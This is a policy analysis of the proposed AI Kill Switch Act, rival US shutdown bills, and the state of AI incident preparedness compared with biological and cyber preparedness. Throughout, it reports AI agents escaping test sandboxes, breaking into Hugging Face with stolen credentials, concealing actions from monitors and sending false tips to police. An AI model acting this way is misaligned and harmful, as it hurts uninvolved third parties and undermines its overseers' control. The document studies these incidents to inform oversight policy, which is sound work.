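The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create both a duty and a power at the federal level. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

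A system would be covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Its operator would be covered if they offered the system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial uses would be exempt.

Both tests could exclude a system for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. If cloud prices halved, a system that would now cost $150 million to develop would cost $75 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. If each model's revenue counts separately, a model launched in February 2027 could not qualify until January 2028, however many people used it. CISA could correct these problems, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

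The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. CISA would also have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

It also doesn't require companies to test their shutdown mechanisms before an emergency. A "technical defect" isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This might excuse a company whose switch failed when it was needed, as OpenAI's automatic stop did on 20 September.

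### When officials could give an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, all of which must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
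- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include subverting a monitor, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is so broad that it might cover a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions, an event that Stix and colleagues class as a mere deviation. But the power is narrow in another way, because the Secretary can act only after an incident has happened. If a monitor showed that a model was about to attack a power grid, officials could act only if they found that it had already concealed something or pursued an unintended goal.

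Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could restrict some accounts and leave the rest of the service running. The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers.

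The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. The bill sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and no response would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it filed within 60 days. Orders have no expiry date, so a company that lost its appeal would depend on the Secretary to lift the order.

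Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, in both cases after a hearing. The larger fine would be severe for a company that only just met the revenue test of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day and could afford the fine for some time. A lawsuit might be the government's stronger tool against such a company, because the Secretary can refer violations to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for appropriate relief.

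### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face breach

If the Act and its rules had been in force in July 2026, the conduct of OpenAI's agents would have fit the loss-of-control trigger fairly well, because they pursued access that their instructions ruled out. No published account describes sabotage of a shutdown or damage close to $100 million.

OpenAI's best defence would have been that the breach began in a structured test. The bill's exclusion covers red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, but the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. The exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could reasonably argue that ExploitGym was a structured test from beginning to end, and the government could reply that breaking into an uninvolved company was not part of any test. Both readings are plausible,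 and a court might have had to choose between them.

The bill also may not cover the models used in the attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude that model. The text allows a broader reading, because it defines a covered system by computing cost alone. Under that reading, a company that qualified through one product would also have to obey orders about its unreleased models. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale, but OpenAI released it in 2026, so it had no revenue from the previous year unless officials counted OpenAI's models together.

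Even if the law is read in the government's favour, an order could hardly have come in time. Nobody knew the agents were OpenAI's until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out, so the Secretary would not have known which company to send an order to.

An order issued then could still have helped somewhat, because OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down the last running version of the research model's family. A government order to stop the whole family, followed by an inspection, might have exposed that version sooner. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from the public would have been much harder to justify as proportionate, because the behaviour had appeared in a test with the usual filters switched off.

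An earlier opportunity for an order meets the legal conditions better in one respect. In May, OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials during training, which isn't obviously "structured testing". An order in late May or June to stop using the model involved might have prevented much of what followed. But OpenAI would have had to recognise how serious its staff's findings were and tell the government, and the doubt about unreleased models would still have applied.

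Lieu and Moran could remove much of the uncertainty by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside a controlled environment and by naming internal models explicitly. Companies could then keep provoking bad behaviour in sealed tests without risking an order.

The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out and three days before the breach became public, which may partly explain the poor fit. The date also weakens the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

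### Rival bills

The FRONTIER Act, the other main proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a similar power to the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That wording would clearly cover an unreleased research model.

But the FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold. To order a halt, the Secretary would need to find in writing that there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning roughly a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The commentary *congress moves at tech pace* reads the bill's separate definition of a reportable incident as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox. On that reading, the government would hear about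 many escapes but could order a halt in only the most dangerous cases.

The FRONTIER Act's orders would also expire. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, puts the limit at about 45 days for a provisional order and generally 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew. Civil penalties for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

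Two other proposals would give officials no power to order a shutdown. The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He worried that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause further delay.

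Paul's concern applies less to Lieu's bill, whose cost and revenue tests would exclude most medical software companies. But a hospital tool built on a covered model could stop working if that model went offline.

The New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It deals with an earlier stage of the problem, directing the standards institute NIST to develop ways for organisations to find AI agents on their networks, verify who built them and monitor what they do. People could also grant and revoke an agent's access under the bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) compares it with the other bills.

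With reliable identification for AI agents, Hugging Face might have known whom to call during the attack. But an agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to identify its builder, so identification standards would help mainly by making unidentified agents stand out. That would work only if most legitimate agents carried identification.

| Bill | What developers or organisations would have to do | Who could order a shutdown | Condition for an order |
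|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Maintain the means to stop large commercial systems | Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety plans, including how they respond to incidents | Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Build a kill switch into advanced models | Nobody in government | None, because the company decides |
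| Stop Rogue AI Act | Use NIST guidelines to identify, monitor and control agents | Nobody in government | None |

Some lawmakers want to go further and bar the release of certain systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

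### Objections to a mandated kill switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a federal standard could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet only the minimum, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This concern is realistic because Lieu's bill doesn't require testing, so a company could comply with a switch that had never been shown to work in an emergency.

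A minimum standard can still help if some companies would otherwise do less. OpenAI built Control Room only after a summer of escapes and a failed automatic stop. The bill would be more useful if it required regular drills in which inspectors measured how long a complete shutdown took and which copies it missed. Companies could use the results to improve, and the public could use them to compare companies.

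Thierer also fears that officials would misuse the power, and he thinks this is more likely than their using it successfully against a cyberattack. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of fears about government control of speech. People increasingly use AI models to find information and write, so a power to shut down these models could also affect speech.

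Lieu's bill contains some protection against abuse. The Secretary must consult other officials, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress, and the company can go to court. But the trigger for loss of control is vague and orders don't expire. The Secretary could also order the suspension of users whom the Secretary identifies as at risk of breaking the law or a service's terms. This would require a covered incident, but after one, officials might be able to suspend people who had little to do with it. A narrower trigger, a time limit and quick approval by a judge would meet much of Thierer's objection without removing the emergency power.

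Bill Gates argues that policymakers should concentrate on mandatory monitoring rather than on shutdown powers, because people can still shut AI systems down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). The events of July support his priorities. OpenAI could stop its agents but did not know what they were doing at Hugging Face, and no shutdown law would have given it that information.

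OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June despite an alert, so monitoring alone is not enough. A rule requiring companies to monitor agents and pause them after a serious alert would probably have helped more in that case than monitoring or a kill switch alone. Neither Kennedy's bill, as he describes it, nor Lieu's directly requires monitoring.

Switching off services that people depend on becomes more dangerous as businesses build more on a few models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of business continuity. An order affecting a hospital or a bank could do more harm than the incident it was meant to stop. Lieu's bill directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules for companies. The bill does not separately require the Secretary to weigh that risk before giving an emergency order, although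 its proportionality requirement might have the same effect.

On balance, the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June supports a shutdown duty. Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not separate out the users the government wanted to exclude. If companies can suspend one account or disable one ability, officials have an alternative to a complete shutdown.

Thierer adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the rules could put American developers at a disadvantage. Staying able to stop a system that a company already hosts probably costs little compared with the $500 million in revenue at which the rules apply. Companies might lose more money if customers who fear a sudden order choose a supplier that the US government can't interrupt.

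### After the November 2026 elections

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. PolicyRisk lists 11 cosponsors as of 5 October, including two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

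The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will help set the majority's agenda from January. Support for kill switches extends beyond his party. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed them in October while opposing a halt to AI development.

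A bill would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, at least four more than the Democrats have. President Trump could still veto it, and before the elections he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

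Democrats also have to decide which bill to support. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The original would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Her revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further, so this change could win his support but lose Republican votes.

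If Congress passed both bills as introduced, Homeland Security and the Commerce Department could each order a shutdown, under different conditions and with different appeals processes. During an emergency, a company could receive one order to restrict a model and another to shut it down. Lawmakers would need to decide in advance which order took priority.

A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, co-chaired by Moran and two others, plans to help write such bills. Although it would have no power to order a shutdown, it also intends to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress.

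## How preparedness for AI compares with biological and cyber preparedness

The shutdown bills concern emergency powers, which are only one part of preparedness. A full comparison with biology and cybersecurity must also cover surveillance, shared definitions, thresholds for action, a lead agency, a written plan, exercises, and countermeasures with the money to maintain them. The United States is the most useful country to examine because most leading AI developers are there and it has elaborate systems for biological and cyber risks.

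A country can have all eight parts and still respond badly. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for its ability to handle epidemics. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. A fair comparison with AI therefore has to consider how well the biological and cyber systems work, as well as whether they exist.

### Surveillance

American doctors and laboratories report about 120 diseases to health departments, which pass the information to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC also tracks viruses in wastewater, which can reveal an outbreak before many people have seen a doctor. The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to assess a worrying event within 48 hours and, if it might be an international emergency, to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours.

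In cybersecurity, organisations and security companies watch for intrusions. Banks, hospitals and others share signs of attack through information-sharing centres for their sectors. CISA publishes a list of software vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and federal civilian agencies must fix them by a set date.

Both fields have many observers who don't depend on whoever caused the problem. With AI agents, the developer holds most of the evidence, and outsiders may see nothing until an agent reaches their systems. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents in training or tests that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder has an interest in the problem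 looking large, but the delays in individual cases are striking:

- An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.
- Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May by its Gemini model.

A reporting law could shorten the second kind of delay but not the first, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

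Some cybersecurity tools are also poorly suited to AI agents. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that monitoring networks, computers and logins may not capture changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted records of an AI system's reasoning as well. Incidents are also hard to investigate afterwards, because a model may act differently when investigators try to reproduce what happened.

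Reporting is a weak point in the older fields too. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they have occurred. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* reported that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA in the meantime. Large AI developers already had to report critical safety incidents to California, while a water company might have had no equivalent duty to CISA (though other regulators have their own rules).

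Cuts have also reduced the older fields' lead. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and stopped funding the information-sharing centre for state and local governments. The CDC lost thousands of employees in the same period, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Even so, hospitals still know whom to call about an unusual infection.

### Definitions and thresholds

AI has nearly caught up with biology and cybersecurity on official definitions, at least on paper. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* gave the US government its first detailed definition of an AI "control incident". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits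 or human oversight.

The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which US law had already defined. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was. But an agent may cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making payments without permission or moving a machine it was told to leave alone.

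The document also defines a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. If staff find that an agent's sandbox had an open route to the internet, for example, that might be a near-miss to investigate even if the agent never used the route. These definitions are voluntary and come from a document about training and evaluation, so companies, regulators and victims don't yet have shared terms for every case.

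AI lags much further behind on thresholds. Under the International Health Regulations, officials ask whether an event:

- has a serious effect on public health,
- is unusual or unexpected,
- carries a significant risk of spreading internationally, or
- carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

A government must notify the WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions. It must also report a few diseases, including smallpox, whatever the answers. Officials can use the questions before anyone has identified the virus or its origin. A similar test would suit AI well, since participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise got stuck trying to work out who was behind an attack.

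The WHO can still act late after it has been told of an outbreak. Its emergency committee could not agree on 22 and 23 January 2020 whether COVID-19 was an international emergency, and the WHO declared one only on 30 January. It declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an international emergency in August 2014, almost five months after the first official reports.

The US government rates cyber incidents from 0 to 5. A level 3 incident is likely to affect areas such as public safety, national security or the economy, and federal agencies set up a joint group to coordinate the response. This scale could cover an AI agent's attack on a hospital, but it rates the effect on victims. It doesn't indicate whether the agent is still running, whether it has copied itself or whether its developer can stop it.

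NIST, NSA and CISA tell each organisation to establish its own severity scores for control incidents and leave a common scoring system to future work. Two companies could therefore rate the same escape differently. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, called for a classified threshold to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that developers of these models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish the framework for these reviews. A secret threshold may well be useful for examining models before release, but a hospital or a cloud company can't use it to judge when an incident has become an emergency.

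### Who is in charge

The Department of Health and Human Services leads the federal health response to an outbreak. Under a 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents, the FBI pursues the attacker, CISA helps the victim and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.

These arrangements can also break down. During COVID-19, the federal lead moved from the health department to the disaster agency FEMA in March 2020, when the epidemic was spreading quickly. Congress later created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but it was largely unstaffed in 2025. Jen Easterly left as director of CISA in January 2025, and the agency had no Senate-confirmed director for the rest of the year. In November 2026, its senior cybersecurity official was still serving in an acting capacity. Such vacancies make a plan harder to carry out, though staff at least know which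 agency should lead.

Officials have had to improvise more with AI. When Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic's models in June 2026, it reportedly contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing.

President Trump responded by announcing the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

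The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. By then it must give the president recommendations on subjects including AI risks, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the Force also agreed at its first meeting to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes a White House account that confirms this. The advisers will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", so they could make the same comparison across the three fields.

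So far the Force looks more like a policy review than an emergency unit. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. But according to Hindustan Times, its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority.

Clayton has already intervened in one case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk, he said officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. This suggests that the Force can get a company's attention, but it doesn't show who would be in charge if agents were attacking several companies at once, or whether the Force would continue after delivering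 its recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, who is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, has criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

Other federal agencies handle parts of this work. NIST and the NSA receive voluntary reports about agents, and CISA and the FBI handle any resulting cyberattacks. The Justice Department formed an AI task force in autumn 2026, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as protecting American technology and prosecuting misuse by states, criminals and companies. The task force wasn't set up to deal with an AI system that misbehaves without being told to.

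### The accord and the channel to China

The White House also has a voluntary agreement with AI companies, which executives signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for putting it into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the main ones:

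- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board should aim to meet by the same date to review compliance.

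An outside auditor could be a real improvement. The summer's incidents showed that companies can overlook their own agents' behaviour, and outsiders have had trouble confirming repairs. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor has said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims independently. But auditors usually examine whether a company has the right controls, and they may visit only occasionally, so they can't replace staff who can stop an agent at any hour.

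On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the wider talks that accompanied it. Such a channel could help if one government had to convince the other that an attack came from a rogue AI. In RAND's exercise, participants who blamed a rogue AI wanted to work with China immediately.

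Health officials have a much more developed channel than the one for AI, which connects only two governments. Every country bound by the International Health Regulations must have an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, and the rules specify what information to send. The AI channel would benefit from published rules on who answers, what counts as an incident and how quickly each side must reply.

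### Written plans and exercises

The US government has a Biological Incident Annex, which assigns tasks to federal departments during an outbreak, and a wider biodefence strategy. For cyber incidents, it has the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. CISA published a draft update only in December 2024. An old plan can mislead responders as agencies and technology change, but they at least have something to debate and amend.

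The US has published no equivalent for a rogue AI. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the government's existing plans for incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quoted that instruction at NIST's workshop ten months later. More than 400 people attended, and NIST published the results in November 2026.

NIST still plans to update its main guide to cyber incidents, SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that one part of the update would cover cyber incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The workshop report warns that existing response methods "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, and that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

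The gap is smaller inside companies, because the October practices outline a response plan. Under these practices, operators should automatically shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke credentials and rebuild compromised systems. Before restarting, they should replay the incident to check that their new controls would have caught it, according to National Law Review. If the incident happened during training, they should also avoid rewarding the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it during the recovery.

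OpenAI's experience in July suggests that a replay is useful but not enough. A replay would have shown whether the rebuilt package server still had the holes that agents used in June, but the agents found new routes to the internet within 47 hours. An operator therefore also needs to let capable agents attack the repaired system in isolation before trusting it.

The United States has practised for biological and cyber emergencies many times. Since 2006 it has run a large cyber exercise called Cyber Storm roughly every two years. In 2019 the health department led Crimson Contagion, in which federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals and companies responded to a simulated influenza pandemic. The exercise exposed confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of protective equipment. Neither problem had been fixed by the time both recurred in the COVID-19 pandemic a few months later.

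CISA ran its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, which is a familiar kind of emergency with a new technology in it. RAND's exercise came closer to simulating a loss of control, but it tested advice to the president rather than the ability to find and stop a system. NIST is considering exercises based on agent failures. Organisers could run a fairly simple operational drill by hiding a harmless agent on several companies' machines, giving responders only one victim's report and measuring how long they take to find every copy.

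### Emergency powers

Emergency powers are far stronger for biological threats than for cyber or AI threats. The health secretary can declare a public health emergency, which makes money and staff easier to move. Federal officials can detain people with certain infectious diseases when they enter the country or travel between states. The Food and Drug Administration can authorise a drug or vaccine before it has full approval. These powers are controversial, and courts limited several COVID-19 measures, but officials don't have to wait for Congress to create them.

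Government powers over cyber risks are patchier. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect or repair a system, but it has no general power to give private companies the same order. Some sectors have their own rules. For instance, if the president declares an emergency affecting the electricity grid, the energy secretary can order grid operators to protect it.

The US government is therefore not much worse placed to deal with AI than with most private computer systems. It has export controls, and Congress may give it shutdown powers, while the European Commission can already withdraw models from the EU market. Unlike in biology, though, neither has a clear power to stop a dangerous system quickly, before it causes serious harm.

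### Countermeasures and money

Health officials can store some of what they need. The Strategic National Stockpile holds drugs, vaccines and equipment, including enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the United States. It cost about $980 million in the 2024 budget year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has found that the stockpile often held less than the government's own experts recommended. In August 2025 the health department cancelled or scaled back 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

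Screening DNA orders can also stop some biological attacks earlier. Many companies that make synthetic DNA check who their customers are and whether orders contain sequences from dangerous viruses and bacteria. Most of this screening is voluntary. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules for federally funded buyers within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Under a comparable check for AI, cloud companies would verify who is renting large numbers of chips.

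Cyber defenders rely on backups, spare equipment and software patches. They can't stockpile patches for vulnerabilities that nobody has found, but once a patch exists, vendors can distribute it to millions of computers within hours. CISA had a budget of nearly $3 billion in 2024, before later cuts.

Nobody has an equivalent stock of countermeasures for a rogue AI. Such a stock might include shutdown systems that inspectors have tested, clean backups of important services, ways of running hospitals or power stations without AI, reserve computing power for investigators, and staff who know how to examine an unfamiliar model. OpenAI's Control Room is one such tool, but it works only on that company's research jobs.

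Ordinary cyber defences would provide some of the protection needed against unsafe AI. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Better patching would leave fewer servers that a self-copying model could break into, even if the clearinghouse never dealt with a rogue AI directly.

AI preparedness gets far less public money than biological or cyber preparedness. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the NIST centre that helped write the October practices. That was about a hundredth of the stockpile's budget and less than a two-hundredth of CISA's. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since AI companies pay for their own monitoring and other agencies also work on AI. But company spending mostly protects the company's own systems, and it doesn't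 pay for a public team that could help a victim when the developer is unknown, unwilling or overwhelmed.

### Risk levels inside AI companies

In their own safety frameworks, AI companies have similarly put more work into defining levels of danger for biological, chemical and cyber misuse than for loss of control.

Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. A model that reaches either level needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter protection for its weights.

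Applying these levels still requires judgment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Outsiders may disagree, but they know which threshold Anthropic applied.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a High model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical model.

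These levels have affected how OpenAI releases its models. In February 2026, it treated a release as High in cybersecurity for the first time, applying the level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model and gave only a small group access to the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Loss of control has some named levels too, including two levels of "instrumental reasoning" that Google DeepMind added to its framework in February 2025. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. DeepMind proposes to respond by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the second level, that monitoring might no longer be enough, and the company said it was still researching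 what to do.

OpenAI has put abilities such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards in a research category, which lacks the High and Critical levels that trigger set protections. Anthropic relies mostly on written arguments in its risk reports, where it weighs a model's tendencies, abilities and monitoring together. These arguments can take account of more evidence than a fixed level can, but they also give the company more room to conclude that its latest model is acceptable.

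The lag is smaller for rules about what to do during an incident. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule applies to an agent that breaks out of a test, a situation for which biological capability levels give staff no guidance. Some protections, such as tighter sandboxes for a Critical cyber model, limit both what a criminal could do with the model and what it could do on its own. But if a company bases its protections only on the risk of misuse, it might apply too few to a model with modest hacking skills and a strong tendency to evade oversight.

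### The eight parts side by side

The claim that AI preparedness lags is strongest for the practical abilities to notice an incident independently, decide quickly that it is an emergency, rehearse the response and have tools ready to use. The claim is weaker for definitions and for powers over private companies, where cyber preparedness also has large gaps. Cyber institutions can handle some of the damage when a rogue agent behaves like a hacker, but they are less prepared to find all its copies or decide whether to withdraw a model that millions of people use.

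| Part | Biology | Cyber | Unsafe AI | AI's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Doctors, laboratories and wastewater tests; staff cuts and US exit from the WHO | Many independent observers; federal reporting rule overdue | Mostly developers' own monitors and victims' reports; some state reporting laws | Large |
| Shared definitions | In international regulations | In US law | Official US definitions since October 2026, but voluntary | Small |
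| Thresholds | Four questions decide when to notify the WHO; declarations can be late | National severity scale from 0 to 5 | No common severity score | Large |
| Lead agency | Health department; confusion in past emergencies | CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director share the work; vacancies at CISA | Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy; no settled lead for an emergency | Moderate |
| Written plan | Biological Incident Annex and biodefence strategy | National plan from 2016, with a draft update | Voluntary practices for companies; no published national plan for a rogue AI | Large nationally, smaller inside companies |
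| Exercises | Large exercises, whose lessons agencies have not always applied | Cyber Storm about every two years | A few discussion exercises; no known national shutdown drill | Large |
| Emergency powers | Broad powers over people, drugs and funding | Strong over federal agencies, patchy over companies | EU power to withdraw models; US export controls and proposed laws | Large behind biology, small behind cyber |
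| Countermeasures and funding | Stockpile of about $1 billion a year, with shortages; mostly voluntary DNA screening | Repairs, backups and a large agency, now with fewer staff | Individual companies' tools; little dedicated public money | Large |

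## Why preparedness for unsafe AI is behind

Some of the possible reasons for the gap will fade sooner than others. Governments gain experience with every incident, but a company may be reluctant to switch off a product for as long as it is profitable.

### No disaster to learn from

Governments built much of their biological and cyber preparedness after something had gone wrong. Cholera epidemics led European states to hold the first International Sanitary Conference in 1851, an early step towards today's International Health Regulations. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Congress passed a bioterrorism law the following June, and in 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines.

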